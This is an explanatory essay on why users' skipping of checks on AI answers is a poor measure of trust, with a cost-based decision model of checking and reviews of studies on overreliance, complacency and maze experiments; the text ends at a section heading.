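# When checking costs too much: why unverified AI answers need not be trusted ones

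## Why unchecked AI answers are read as trusted ones

People who use AI systems for work or study check some of the answers and use others without checking them. Researchers, companies and survey firms count these checks, and many of them take a low count as a sign that users trust the system. That is reasonable in some settings, but not when checking is so burdensome that even users who doubt an answer skip it.

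Suppose two colleagues use the same chatbot, and each believes that about one in ten of its answers is wrong. One has received a payment of £4,312 that matches no single invoice, so she asks which of sixty open invoices add up to it. The chatbot lists four, and she checks the sum in ten seconds. The other colleague asks for a summary of what a dozen papers report about a drug's side effects. Checking it would mean reading the relevant parts of the papers, which would take the rest of the afternoon, so he pastes it into his memo unchecked. A manager who sees only who checked might conclude that he trusts the chatbot more than she does, although they have the same doubts and his answer would take much longer to check.

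### Trust, reliance and the cost of a check

Checking, or verification, is anything a user does to find out whether a particular output is correct before relying on it, such as adding up the invoices, opening a cited source, running code or asking someone who knows. The checking cost is the time, mental effort, money and access that one check takes. The production cost is what the user would have spent doing the same work without the AI. Finding the four invoices by hand might take an hour and checking them ten seconds, so the ratio of checking cost to production cost is about 0.003. Writing the summary from scratch might take five hours and checking it four, so the ratio is 0.8. When the ratio is near 1, using the AI and checking its output saves almost nothing over doing the work oneself.

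Reliance means using the output, whatever the user thinks of it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, define trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent can be a human being or a machine. They draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. The man with the summary does the opposite, relying on something he doubts because checking it takes effort.

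The other standard definition comes from research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters to oneself. They add that this holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They had in mind a party that acts of its own will, so applying the definition to software stretches it somewhat. Their distinction between being willing to take a risk and taking it still carries over well. People are exposed to risk only when they act on their trust, and whether they act also depends on the stakes, the balance of power and the alternatives.

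According to *Trust Us*, a conference paper on appropriate trust in AI, researchers in its field cite these two definitions most, and the two fit together because a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and the outcome is trust as an intention. Trust is not the same as leaving an answer unchecked under either definition.

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat it as how often people agree with an AI when it is wrong, so a user who receives twenty wrong answers and accepts twelve has an overreliance of 60 per cent. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust. A person can overrely without overtrusting. If the drug summary turns out to be wrong, the man who used it has overrelied, even though his estimate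 that one answer in ten is wrong may have been accurate.

### Checking as an inverse measure of trust

Philosophers use the term "trust as anti-monitoring" for the idea that people check less when they trust more, and often trace the idea to Annette Baier's work in the 1980s. The usual example is a car owner who trusts her mechanic and so lets him work without standing over him. Similarly, in organisational research, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman cite a 1958 analysis by Strickland, who suggested that low trust leads supervisors to watch their workers more closely.

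Using checks to measure trust is convenient for researchers because checks leave traces, such as clicks, opened links and time spent on a source, and nobody has to ask the user anything. Questionnaires depend on what respondents take "trust" to mean and on how well they know their own minds. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) suspect that studies may disagree about whether explanations raise trust because researchers define and measure it differently, some by questionnaire and some by behaviour.

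Their own experiment used both kinds of measure. They recruited 303 people online, had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing, and asked for a trust rating from 1 to 10 after every answer. Answers came with no citation, one citation or five. Some participants saw citations that were real search results for the answer, while others saw citations drawn at random from those attached to earlier participants' questions. The researchers counted a check when a participant held the mouse over a citation number, which brought up the web address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with at least one citation, or 9.77 per cent, and those answers tended to get lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the anti-monitoring view.

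The result does support inferring checking from doubt. But reading a low checking rate as high trust requires inferring a lack of doubt from a lack of checking, and that inference holds only if nothing else keeps people from checking. In practice, this means assuming that checking takes the same effort for all the people, tasks or tools being compared, an assumption few studies state. A pharmacist and a patient with the same question need very different amounts of effort to check the answer. The effort can also differ between tasks, like the invoices and the summary, or between tools, when one links each sentence to the passage behind it and the other gives no sources.

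A standard illustration of reliance on automation makes it easy to miss the assumption that people trust what they don't check. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) describes a driver who relies on her car's collision warning by changing lanes without looking over her shoulder when the system is silent. A glance takes about a second, so it is natural to infer that a driver who skips it feels safe. The same inference is weaker for a car owner who doesn't watch her mechanic, since plenty of people leave their cars with mechanics they half suspect. Watching him would take up her morning, and unless she knows engines she would learn little from it.

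Vasconcelos and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They expect people to sometimes skip verifying an answer when it takes about as much effort as doing the task by hand. In one of their examples, an AI answers a reading-comprehension question and explains itself in a paragraph that takes about as much effort to study as the passage. They describe overreliance as a strategic choice, whereas earlier researchers attributed it to cognitive bias or badly calibrated trust, and they support their view with experiments on mazes of varying difficulty. They did not examine trust itself, so their work shows that the effort of checking can matter, but not how much trust matters in comparison. They also note that a user who skips the check can either accept the answer or drop it and do the task alone. A record of checks therefore doesn't establish reliance unless it also shows what the user did with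 the answer.

### Two causes of one behaviour

A confound is a second cause that affects the measured behaviour, so an observer cannot attribute the behaviour to the first cause alone. When researchers treat checking as a sign of how much users trust an AI, the effort that checking takes is a confound. If that effort varies independently of the groups being compared, a researcher will misjudge individual users, but the averages may still be right. The problem is worse when effort differs systematically between the groups, as it does between accountants with invoices and analysts with literature summaries. The difference in effort could explain the entire gap in checking between those two groups.

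Trust and the cost of checking both affect whether people check an AI's answers, and they also affect each other. A researcher therefore can't simply measure the cost, adjust for it and attribute any remaining differences in checking to trust.

Cost can act on trust through experience. On Lee and See's account a person's beliefs rest on the information available and on what has happened to them so far. A user who can seldom afford a check seldom catches an error, and a good first impression may then survive for months with nothing to correct it. A low checking cost can also raise trust merely by being visible. Ding and colleagues had expected that people would trust an answer more if they could check it, whether or not they did, and participants did give higher ratings to answers with citations, even random ones. (Citations may also work as endorsements, so the whole rise need not come from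 the chance to check.)

Trust can also increase the work of checking by leading users to hand over larger jobs. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman write that a supervisor's trust affects how far she will empower an employee, for instance by letting him handle an important account. Similarly, a confident AI user is likely to ask for a whole review where a wary one would ask for a single figure, and the review takes far more work to check. The confident user will then check less often both because she trusts the AI and because checking takes more work, and counting her checks doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

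These cross-links can reverse the expected relation, and Ding and colleagues' data come close to showing this. Among answers with citations, checking was associated with lower trust. Between versions of the chatbot, the relation was reversed. Participants who saw citations made some checks and gave higher trust ratings, while those who saw none had nothing to hover over and gave lower ratings. The second group's count of zero checks is partly an artefact, because the website recorded only hovers and would have missed any lookups elsewhere. Still, a company that treated checking as a sign of distrust and compared the two versions' checking rates would wrongly conclude that participants trusted the version without citations more.

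The comparison between one citation and five shows more clearly that checking can change without a detectable change in rated trust. Participants shown five citations were significantly more likely to check than those shown one, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Five citations give participants more to look at and perhaps more to move the mouse over by accident.

The central correlation may arise partly because checking affects trust. Participants could inspect a citation before they rated the answer, and someone who hovered over a citation number and found an irrelevant address would have good reason to lower their rating. Ding and colleagues accounted for random citations in their analysis, which removes some of this concern. They did not measure how much effort checking took. Hovering takes almost none, but it reveals only an address, so participants would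 have had to investigate further to find out whether the answer was right.

### The behavioural definition of trust

Some philosophers would say that the problem rests on a mistake about the word "trust". If trusting a system means relying on it without monitoring it, then anyone who accepts an unchecked answer trusts the system, and we don't have to infer a hidden attitude that might not be there. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, summarise the anti-monitoring account in nearly these terms and count it as an advantage that monitoring can be measured. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, goes further. He treats trust as a property of reliance that measures how efficient the reliance is, given the monitoring a person invests and the gain they expect. It follows, he writes, that "whenever there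 is reliance, there is also trust".

This approach has much in its favor. Accounts that tie trust to goodwill or moral commitment fit people much better than software, and Ferrario points to systematic reviews which found that experiments on trust in AI have not produced consistent evidence. Defining trust in terms of resources at least gives experimenters something to count. And for some purposes, the user's attitude does not matter. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong AI readings reach patients needs to know how often doctors accept them, whatever the doctors think of the software.

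The problem with the definition is that it doesn't distinguish confidence from resignation. Some users skip the check because they expect the answer to be right, while others expect problems but lack the time, access to the sources or any other way to get the work done. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe the same thing among employees, who may cooperate with someone they do not trust when they lack alternatives.

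Ferrario and Loi distinguish relying on an AI without monitoring it from also believing it is trustworthy. They call a disposition to rely without monitoring, in the absence of any belief about trustworthiness, "simple trust", and mention lack of time as one possible cause. "Paradigmatic trust" also requires such a belief, and in the version they favour, the belief must be justified and must be the reason the monitoring drops. In a footnote, they imagine a physician who has good grounds to think a medical AI reliable and wishes he could supervise or test it, but is not free to do so. By their standard, he does not have the trust they are after, because his belief is not why he does not monitor the AI. A checking rate does not show why users did not check, which a researcher needs to know to sort them into these categories. The 2025 account has the same gap, because Ferrario allows that a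 high level of trust can come from either economical use of monitoring or strong confidence in the system's reliability.

Users who skip checking because they trust the system need different remedies from those who skip it because checking takes too long. If users are too confident, it can help to tell them how often the system errs, or to let them see it fail. The man with the drug summary already believes that one answer in ten is wrong, and if that is about right, another warning won't help him. He needs a summary that links each claim to its source sentence, or an employer who gives him the afternoon to check. The links might not help a colleague who trusts the summary and sees no reason to open them.

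Resignation and confidence lead to different behaviour when the effort of checking changes. If checking the summary took one minute, the resigned user would probably start checking, and the confident one would carry on as before. The distinction therefore matters even to a defender of the behavioural definition who thinks a science of behaviour can do without private states.

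## Working out when skipping a check makes sense

A user with an AI answer can use it, check it first, or put it aside and do the work herself. Her best choice depends on how much she doubts the answer, but also on how long a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do. Simple arithmetic shows when a check is worth doing, and how much an observer can learn about a user's trust from a check she skipped.

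### Three options and their costs

Let p be the user's believed error chance, meaning her own estimate of the probability that this answer is wrong. It is the part of trust that bears on whether to check. If she uses a wrong answer she loses L, the stakes. A check costs V and finds an error that is there with probability d, the detection rate. Repairing an error she has found costs R, and doing the work without the AI costs P. To keep the sums short, assume that her own work and her repairs contain no errors and that a check never condemns a correct answer. The average costs are then:

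- accepting the answer unchecked: pL
- checking it: V + pdR + p(1 − d)L
- doing the work herself: P

The check costs her V whether or not the answer is wrong. With probability pd, the answer is wrong and she catches the error, which costs her R to repair. With probability p(1 − d), the answer is wrong and she misses the error, so she still suffers the full loss.

Checking beats accepting when V + pdR + p(1 − d)L is less than pL. The loss from missed errors, p(1 − d)L, appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves V < pd(L − R), or p > V/[d(L − R)]. The right-hand side of the last inequality is the checking threshold, the believed chance of error above which checking is better. It rises with the cost of the check and falls as the stakes grow.

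The task takes 30 minutes by hand, and so does a repair, because finding an error means starting again. An error that goes unnoticed takes 300 minutes to sort out later, and a check finds nine errors in ten. If a check takes 3 minutes, the user should check the answer only when the probability of an error is above 3/(0.9 × 270), or about 1.2 per cent. Once that probability passes about 47 per cent, she does better to do the task by hand from the start.

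If a check takes 27 minutes, checking is better than accepting only when p is above 11 per cent. But once p passes 10 per cent, doing the work herself is better than either. So checking is never her best option, and she accepts the answer when p is below 10 per cent and does the work herself when it is above.

The expected costs for four users with different doubts, in minutes, look like this:

| Believed error chance | Accept | Check (3-minute check) | Check (27-minute check) | Do the work oneself | Cheapest with a 3-minute check | Cheapest with a 27-minute check |
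|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3.6 | 27.6 | 30 | accept | accept |
| 8% | 24 | 7.6 | 31.6 | 30 | check | accept |
| 20% | 60 | 14.4 | 38.4 | 30 | check | redo |
| 60% | 180 | 37.2 | 61.2 | 30 | redo | redo |

The user who puts the chance of an error at 8 per cent checks the answer when checking takes 3 minutes and accepts it unchecked when checking takes 27. Across all four users, this increase in checking time lowers the checking rate from half to zero, even though their opinions of the AI stay the same.

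In general, checking can be the cheapest option only if V/P, the ratio of checking cost to production cost, is below d(1 − R/L). This limit comes from comparing checking with accepting and redoing at p = P/L, where those two cost the same. With the numbers above, the limit is 0.81, or a check of about 24 minutes. The drug summary described earlier had a ratio of 0.8, so if a mistake in it costs ten times as much as writing it, and rereading the papers catches nine errors in ten, checking is only just worth considering, and a hastier reading would rule it out.

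The conclusion "never check" depends on assuming that people's own work is free of errors. If the user gets one task in twenty wrong herself, redoing the work takes the equivalent of 45 minutes on average once the losses from her errors are counted. The 27-minute check then becomes the best option when the AI's error rate is between roughly 12 and 26 per cent. At 8 per cent, the user still accepts the answer unchecked.

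Measuring costs in minutes is also only a convenience. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when people should stop to confirm what an AI agent has done during a task with many steps, and it too counts only time. The paper suggests that the cost of redoing a step could also include money, emotional costs and risk. The rule can include these if someone is prepared to express them all in one unit, which is easier for money than for emotional costs.

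### What an observer can infer from a skipped check

Suppose an observer knows every quantity except p and sees the user accept an answer without checking it. If a check takes 3 minutes, p must be below 1.2 per cent, which is good evidence that she trusts the answer. If it takes 27 minutes, p could be anything below 10 per cent. The observer learns only an upper limit on her doubt, and that limit rises as checks take longer.

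In the example, each extra minute of checking raises the limit by about 0.4 percentage points, until it reaches 10 per cent and doing the work oneself becomes the better option. But some users, such as a patient asking whether two medicines interact, can't work out the answer themselves. If the patient must have an answer and the other numbers stay the same, a 100-minute check puts the limit at 41 per cent. At 243 minutes the limit reaches 100 per cent, and accepting the answer is then consistent with any belief about whether it is right.

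An observer can learn more about the error rate users expect when users choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models a check as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises with every minute, but ever more slowly. In its example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to sort out if nobody finds it. The worker should not check if fewer than about 0.85 per cent of answers are wrong. Above that, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so a worker who expects 8.5 per cent of answers to be wrong should search for about 11.5 minutes. An observer who knew the finding, repair and sorting-out times could work out the expected error rate from those 11.5 minutes. If the worker did not check, the observer would learn only that the expected rate was below about 0.85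 per cent.

Users can also skip checks because they strongly distrust the AI's answers. In the table, the two users who skip a 3-minute check put the chance of error at 1 per cent and 60 per cent. Checking is most attractive at middling levels of doubt, because someone who expects the answer to be wrong has little reason to spend time confirming that. A researcher who inferred trust from a low checking rate would group the most sceptical of the four users with the most trusting.

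People do behave like this user. In *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), an interview study of people who use a bird-identification app, some participants disregarded an identification when they couldn't verify it. The rule covers this choice if P stands for what the user loses by not having the answer, which may be very little for a casual birdwatcher. The participants also trusted the app more when it named a species common in the area and less when it named a rare one. The value of p therefore depends on the particular answer, and a single rating of trust in the app would average over very different values.

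### Low stakes, weak checks and differing skill

The threshold also depends on how much time a mistake loses. If a mistake loses 60 minutes instead of 300, the threshold for the 3-minute check rises from 1.2 to 11 per cent, and the user at 8 per cent stops checking. If it loses less than about 33 minutes, the check is never the best choice, however doubtful the user is, because repairing the error takes nearly as long as the time it would lose.

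*PA-User* (2026), a program that simulates how people deal with AI-generated content, gives each simulated user a level of trust, a set of stakes and a limited amount of effort. The user then accepts, verifies or discards each item. Stakes run from 0.95 for medicine to 0.20 for casual questions. With all stakes set to zero, the simulated users accept everything, however little they trust it. This result follows from how the researchers wrote the program, so it isn't evidence about people, but it shows that a realistic model of checking needs trust and stakes as separate inputs.

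Real data can't always show whether people skip checks because they trust the AI too much or because they have little to lose from a mistake. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants got a task chosen to lie just beyond what the AI did well. Those who used the AI finished faster than those who worked without it, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo concludes that the published data cannot separate the two explanations. In his model, excessive trust makes people faster and worse. A worker in his example who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of working time but loses about 33 minutes overall. However, a worker who judges the error rate accurately would also check very little in an experiment where a mistake mattered little to them.

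A weak check affects the threshold in much the same way as a slow one, because the threshold depends on V/d, the time the check takes divided by its chance of catching an error. A 3-minute check that finds one error in ten has the same threshold as a 27-minute check that finds nine in ten, about 11 per cent. A user who skips a quick look at an answer may therefore have judged, correctly, that it wouldn't find anything.

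Her decision depends on the detection rate she assumes, which may be far from the true one. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study that followed people's problem-solving with AI over three waves, found that participants' confidence in their ability to verify solutions exceeded their actual ability by 32.2 percentage points. Such overconfidence makes checking look more worthwhile than it is, so people can check more often and still miss many errors. A high checking rate therefore doesn't prove that the checks are effective either.

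Skill changes several of the quantities at once. Suppose an expert has the original numbers and a 3-minute check. A novice needs 120 minutes to do the work, another 120 for a repair, and 15 for a check that finds only half the errors. With the same 300 minutes at stake, the expert should check if she puts the chance of error above 1.2 per cent, and the novice only if he puts it above about 17 per cent. If both put it at 8 per cent, she checks and he doesn't. Each choice makes sense given that person's numbers, though someone comparing their records might well decide that novices are gullible.

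Some work has no easy check at any level of skill. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, argues that judging whether a step in a proof is valid, or whether a model suits a problem, takes essentially the same competence as doing the work. It may take more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. A student who can recite a definition but not use it will struggle to check an argument that depends on it. Giving that student an AI's proof saves the work of producing one but does little to help the student tell whether it is right.

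### Small differences in checking ability

The rule also implies that small differences between people can produce large differences in behaviour. If the user in the original example believes an answer has an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, she switches from checking to accepting when a check takes about 19.4 minutes. A colleague with the same belief should check every answer if each check takes 19 minutes, but none if each takes 20.

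Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this kind of switch in a more general model. (*The verification divide*, an online training module, lists the paper as accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.) Workers decide whether to hand a task to the AI and, if they do, how much effort to put into checking the result. Those who find an error redo the task. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the work themselves and in how many errors they catch for a given effort. The employer also has a stake in the outcome, usually a larger one than the worker's.

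Workers in the model follow one of three patterns: working by hand, delegating without a check, or delegating with one. Delegation is all or nothing, because if delegating some work is worthwhile at the best level of checking, delegating more of the same work is too. A tiny change in ability can therefore move a worker from one pattern to another.

With the default numbers in the paper's model, the AI gets 65 per cent of tasks right and the worker gets 75 per cent right. The worker is quick and needs little effort to do the work by hand. If her checking ability is below about 0.35 on the model's scale, she does everything herself. Just above that point, she hands everything to the AI and checks with about three-quarters of the maximum effort, which catches roughly a third of its errors. Her success rate falls from 75 to 74 per cent. She makes this switch without bias or excessive trust, because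 the effort she saves leaves her slightly better off, though the employer is slightly worse off.

This sudden change occurs between working by hand and delegating with a check. Between delegating without a check and delegating with one, checking effort in the model rises gradually from zero, because workers can check a little. So whether real checking changes suddenly or gradually as people get better at it depends partly on whether a quick, partial check is possible. My three-option rule doesn't allow partial checks, so every switch is sudden.

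Huang and colleagues also vary what workers believe and how much time they have. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate more than they should, and workers who are short of time shift towards delegating or checking less. Both can increase the amount of unchecked output, so even in the model, an employer can't tell from that amount alone whether workers trust the AI or lack the time to check it.

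The evidence that real workers behave this way is thin. The paper applies the model to one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings, as an illustration and not a test. The clinician matched the experts on 44.7 per cent of 38 cases when working alone and on 39.5 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone matched them on 36.8 per cent. From these figures, the paper estimates that the clinician caught 9.3 per cent of the AI's errors. But 36.8 and 39.5 per cent of 38 cases are 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate depends on a difference of one case.

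*The verification divide* connects the model to a field trial in Kenya, where an AI adviser helped small-business owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling. The trial sorted owners by past performance rather than by their ability to catch errors. The module also cites a customer-service experiment in which the weakest performers gained most.

Lijo did find a sharp switch, though in an AI system. He had an AI reviewer check short briefs against company filings and told it the costs and the drafter's error rate. As the stated rate rose, the reviewer went from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything, near the point where the costs broke even. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and 22.5 per cent of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none before. Because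 the reviewer's instructions included the costs, this was an easy test for a theory about weighing costs, and Lijo notes that the result is not direct evidence about people.

### Complacency and the optimal rate of monitoring

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators had a similar argument long before chatbots. They use "complacency" to mean inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that nobody can call monitoring inadequate without first working out how much would have been right. An operator with many instruments to watch should look at each only now and then. On their view, she is complacent only if she looks less often than the optimal rate, and even at that rate she will miss some failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault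 of poor systems design".

The same article reports a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human-factors specialist, to drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person saw the risk and, if so, whether she chose to tolerate it. Not seeing the risk corresponds closely to a low p, and choosing to tolerate it to a high threshold. Accident investigators often don't separate the two. When Britain's rail accident investigators reviewed accidents and incidents to track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 per cent of them. A label that broad doesn't much help a railway decide whether to retrain its staff or make the safe procedure quicker.

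Measuring complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense requires a standard to compare people with. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey set one in their 2008 paper, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. To verify a diagnosis, a student had to click on the relevant readings, such as tank levels and gas flows, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and scored students by the share they looked at, from zero (extreme complacency) to one (no complacency).

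On average, the students looked at 60 per cent of the relevant readings. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent of them followed it. Those who caught the error had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it, so the score does measure something that matters for catching errors. But a fifth of those who followed the false advice had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, which illustrates a detection rate below one.

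This standard is based on what a complete check needs and doesn't account for the time and attention the check takes. The students also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared about once a minute, and the aid had correctly diagnosed eleven faults in the session before its false diagnosis. Nobody can tell whether looking at 60 per cent of the readings was careless or a fair compromise without knowing how much the students' attention was worth and how bad a wrong repair would be. A student who made the compromise deliberately still counts as complacent under this standard.

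*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to quantify how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and works out the most efficient strategy. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so the authors doubt that it explains the poor monitoring. They also find that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the three-option rule a more reliable AI warrants fewer checks. The "optimal" rate of checking therefore depends on what the modeller includes, and so does any judgement that someone is complacent.

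Other research on automation is consistent with people checking less when checking demands more of them, even if they don't weigh those demands optimally. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, note that established models of monitoring assume that what people look at depends on its expected value and the effort needed to get it. Some theorists infer that checking a historically reliable system less often is a sensible adaptation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, which is when checking one takes the most attention away from the others. But the review also found that automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's mistakes, affects experts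 as well as novices and resists training and instructions. That is harder to explain as a sensible response to the demands of checking.

### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

The dispute over complacency is closely related to the question of what counts as appropriate reliance on AI advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two answers. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when she accepts advice from an AI she can expect to outperform her and rejects it otherwise, regardless of whether the particular advice turns out to be right.

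They prefer to grade the strategy rather than the outcome. Suppose a person gets 60 per cent of cases right, the AI gets 99.999 per cent right, and the person is unsure about the case at hand. She should take the AI's advice. If this is the one case in 100,000 where the AI fails, grading by outcome makes her reliance inappropriate. In another of their examples, two loan applications are identical in every recorded respect and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes the same decision right for one borrower and wrong for the other, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand.

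The usual measure of overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that a user accepts. When a check takes 3 minutes, the user who puts the chance of error at 8 per cent catches nine in ten wrong answers, so her overreliance is 10 per cent. When a check takes 27 minutes, she skips it and accepts every wrong answer, so her overreliance is 100 per cent. She chose the option with the lowest expected loss in both cases, so the measure is a poor guide to whether she has misjudged the AI.

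Fok and Weld's definition also leaves out the time the work takes, since it compares only the accuracy of the person and the AI. In the worked example, the user's own work is always right and the AI's is wrong 8 per cent of the time, so by their standard she should never rely on the AI. Yet redoing the work takes her 30 minutes, while accepting the answer loses her 24 on average. An assessment of her strategy should therefore count her time as well as her accuracy. It should also check whether her 8 per cent figure is about right, because a strategy that makes sense given a false belief can still be a bad one. Fok and Weld warn that a team's performance may suffer when people misjudge how accurate they are relative to the AI.

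### People who don't calculate

People rarely estimate a detection rate before deciding whether to open a link. Most check from habit or because something looks odd, and the finding that automation bias resists training suggests that these habits don't closely match when a check is worthwhile. An observer shouldn't take the exact figures literally, because someone who skips a 3-minute check might think the answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and just not have got round to checking it.

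However, the argument requires only that people check less when checking takes more effort, other things being equal. They can do this out of habit, without calculating anything. A user who has several times lost half an hour chasing references will probably stop chasing them, and may never think about why. If people do respond to effort in this way, a skipped 3-minute check is still better evidence of trust than a skipped 27-minute one, though neither shows exactly how much the user trusts the answer. If effort doesn't affect checking at all, the confound disappears, and differences in checking between tasks would have to come from trust or from something else. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are among those that bear on which of these is true.

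## Experiments that make checking harder or easier

If people check less when checking takes more effort, changing that effort without changing the AI should change their behaviour. In one experiment, sixteen adults aged 65 to 74 and sixteen aged 18 to 28 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. The researchers varied the penalty for an error and the burden of verification. They counted participants as relying on the aid when they agreed with it and did not do the task by hand. Participants could therefore only accept an answer or redo the task, so the ratio of checking effort to production effort was 1.

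Participants relied on the aid less when the stakes were higher, as the decision rule implies. But according to the published abstract, they relied on it more when the effort of verification was lower. The rule implies the opposite, because counting is more often worthwhile when it takes less effort. The word "lower" may be a slip, or some feature of the task may have produced the pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence about stakes than about the effort of checking.

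The older adults adjusted their behaviour less than the younger ones when the costs changed. The researchers suggest that the older adults may have found it harder to keep track of the costs, and advise designers to state such costs explicitly. The sample was small, with sixteen people per age group, but the finding complicates comparisons between groups, because two groups could trust an aid equally and face the same costs, yet check at different rates if one tracks the costs less closely.

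### Checking a route through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues built a task in which checking an answer could be much quicker than finding it. Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to find the one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in some conditions, showed its route. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall somewhere, so participants could find the error by following the route, without solving the maze.

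The easy, medium and hard mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Each had four exits, so someone who ignored the AI and guessed would agree with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in a yes-or-no task. The AI was right on exactly 80 per cent of the mazes. People working alone in pilot studies got 83.5 per cent right, so neither was clearly more accurate on average.

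The researchers also tried to keep trust constant. They called the system "the AI" and its answers "suggestions", told participants that they could reject them, and gave no accuracy figure. They gave no feedback during the main part of the study, because people react strongly to seeing an algorithm fail. They did give feedback in a training round, where participants doing easy and medium mazes saw the AI get two out of ten wrong, so these participants had some basis for estimating its error rate. The main outcome they measured was overreliance.

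For the first study, the researchers recruited 340 people online and paid each a flat $4 for about 20 minutes. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. In each half, 85 people did 30 easy and medium mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions. Hard mazes take longer, so the other 85 people did 15 hard ones, three of them with wrong suggestions.

The main results of this study and two of the later ones were:

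| Study | Mazes | Comparison | Difference in log-odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (95% interval) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | medium v. easy | no route shown | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
| 1 | easy | no route v. highlighted route | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| 1 | medium | no route v. highlighted route | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| 1 | hard | no route v. highlighted route | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
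| 2 | medium | written v. highlighted route | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| 2 | hard | written v. highlighted route | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| 4 | hard | $0.01 v. $0.50 bonus | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |
| 4 | hard | no route v. highlighted route | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 12 |

The odds are a participant's chance of accepting a wrong suggestion divided by her chance of rejecting it, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The estimates are not differences between proportions, which can't exceed 1. In *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, a workshop paper on the first study, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) repeat the analysis with a logistic model, which works in log-odds, and get nearly the same figures.

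Their coefficients imply that, with no route highlighted, a typical participant accepts 0.3 per cent of wrong suggestions on a typical easy maze, 20 per cent on a medium one and 67 per cent on a hard one. With a highlighted route, the figures are 0.3, 9 and 27 per cent. (This assumes that one of the models in the 2022 appendix uses "hard" for the medium mazes, as the matching estimates suggest.) Averages over all participants would be less extreme, because people and mazes vary.

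Overreliance was much higher in larger mazes, and the highlighted route clearly reduced it in hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this to mean that an explanation helps when it saves a lot of effort. The evidence that it helps *only* then is weaker. In easy mazes, participants almost never accepted a wrong suggestion even without the highlighted route, so the route could hardly have helped. In medium mazes, the result is inconclusive, but the best estimate is that the route more than halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. The intervals for medium and hard mazes also overlap a great deal. The drop was 40 percentage points in hard mazes and 10 in medium ones, but much of that difference comes from the higher starting rate in hard mazes.

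### Changing the explanation and the stakes

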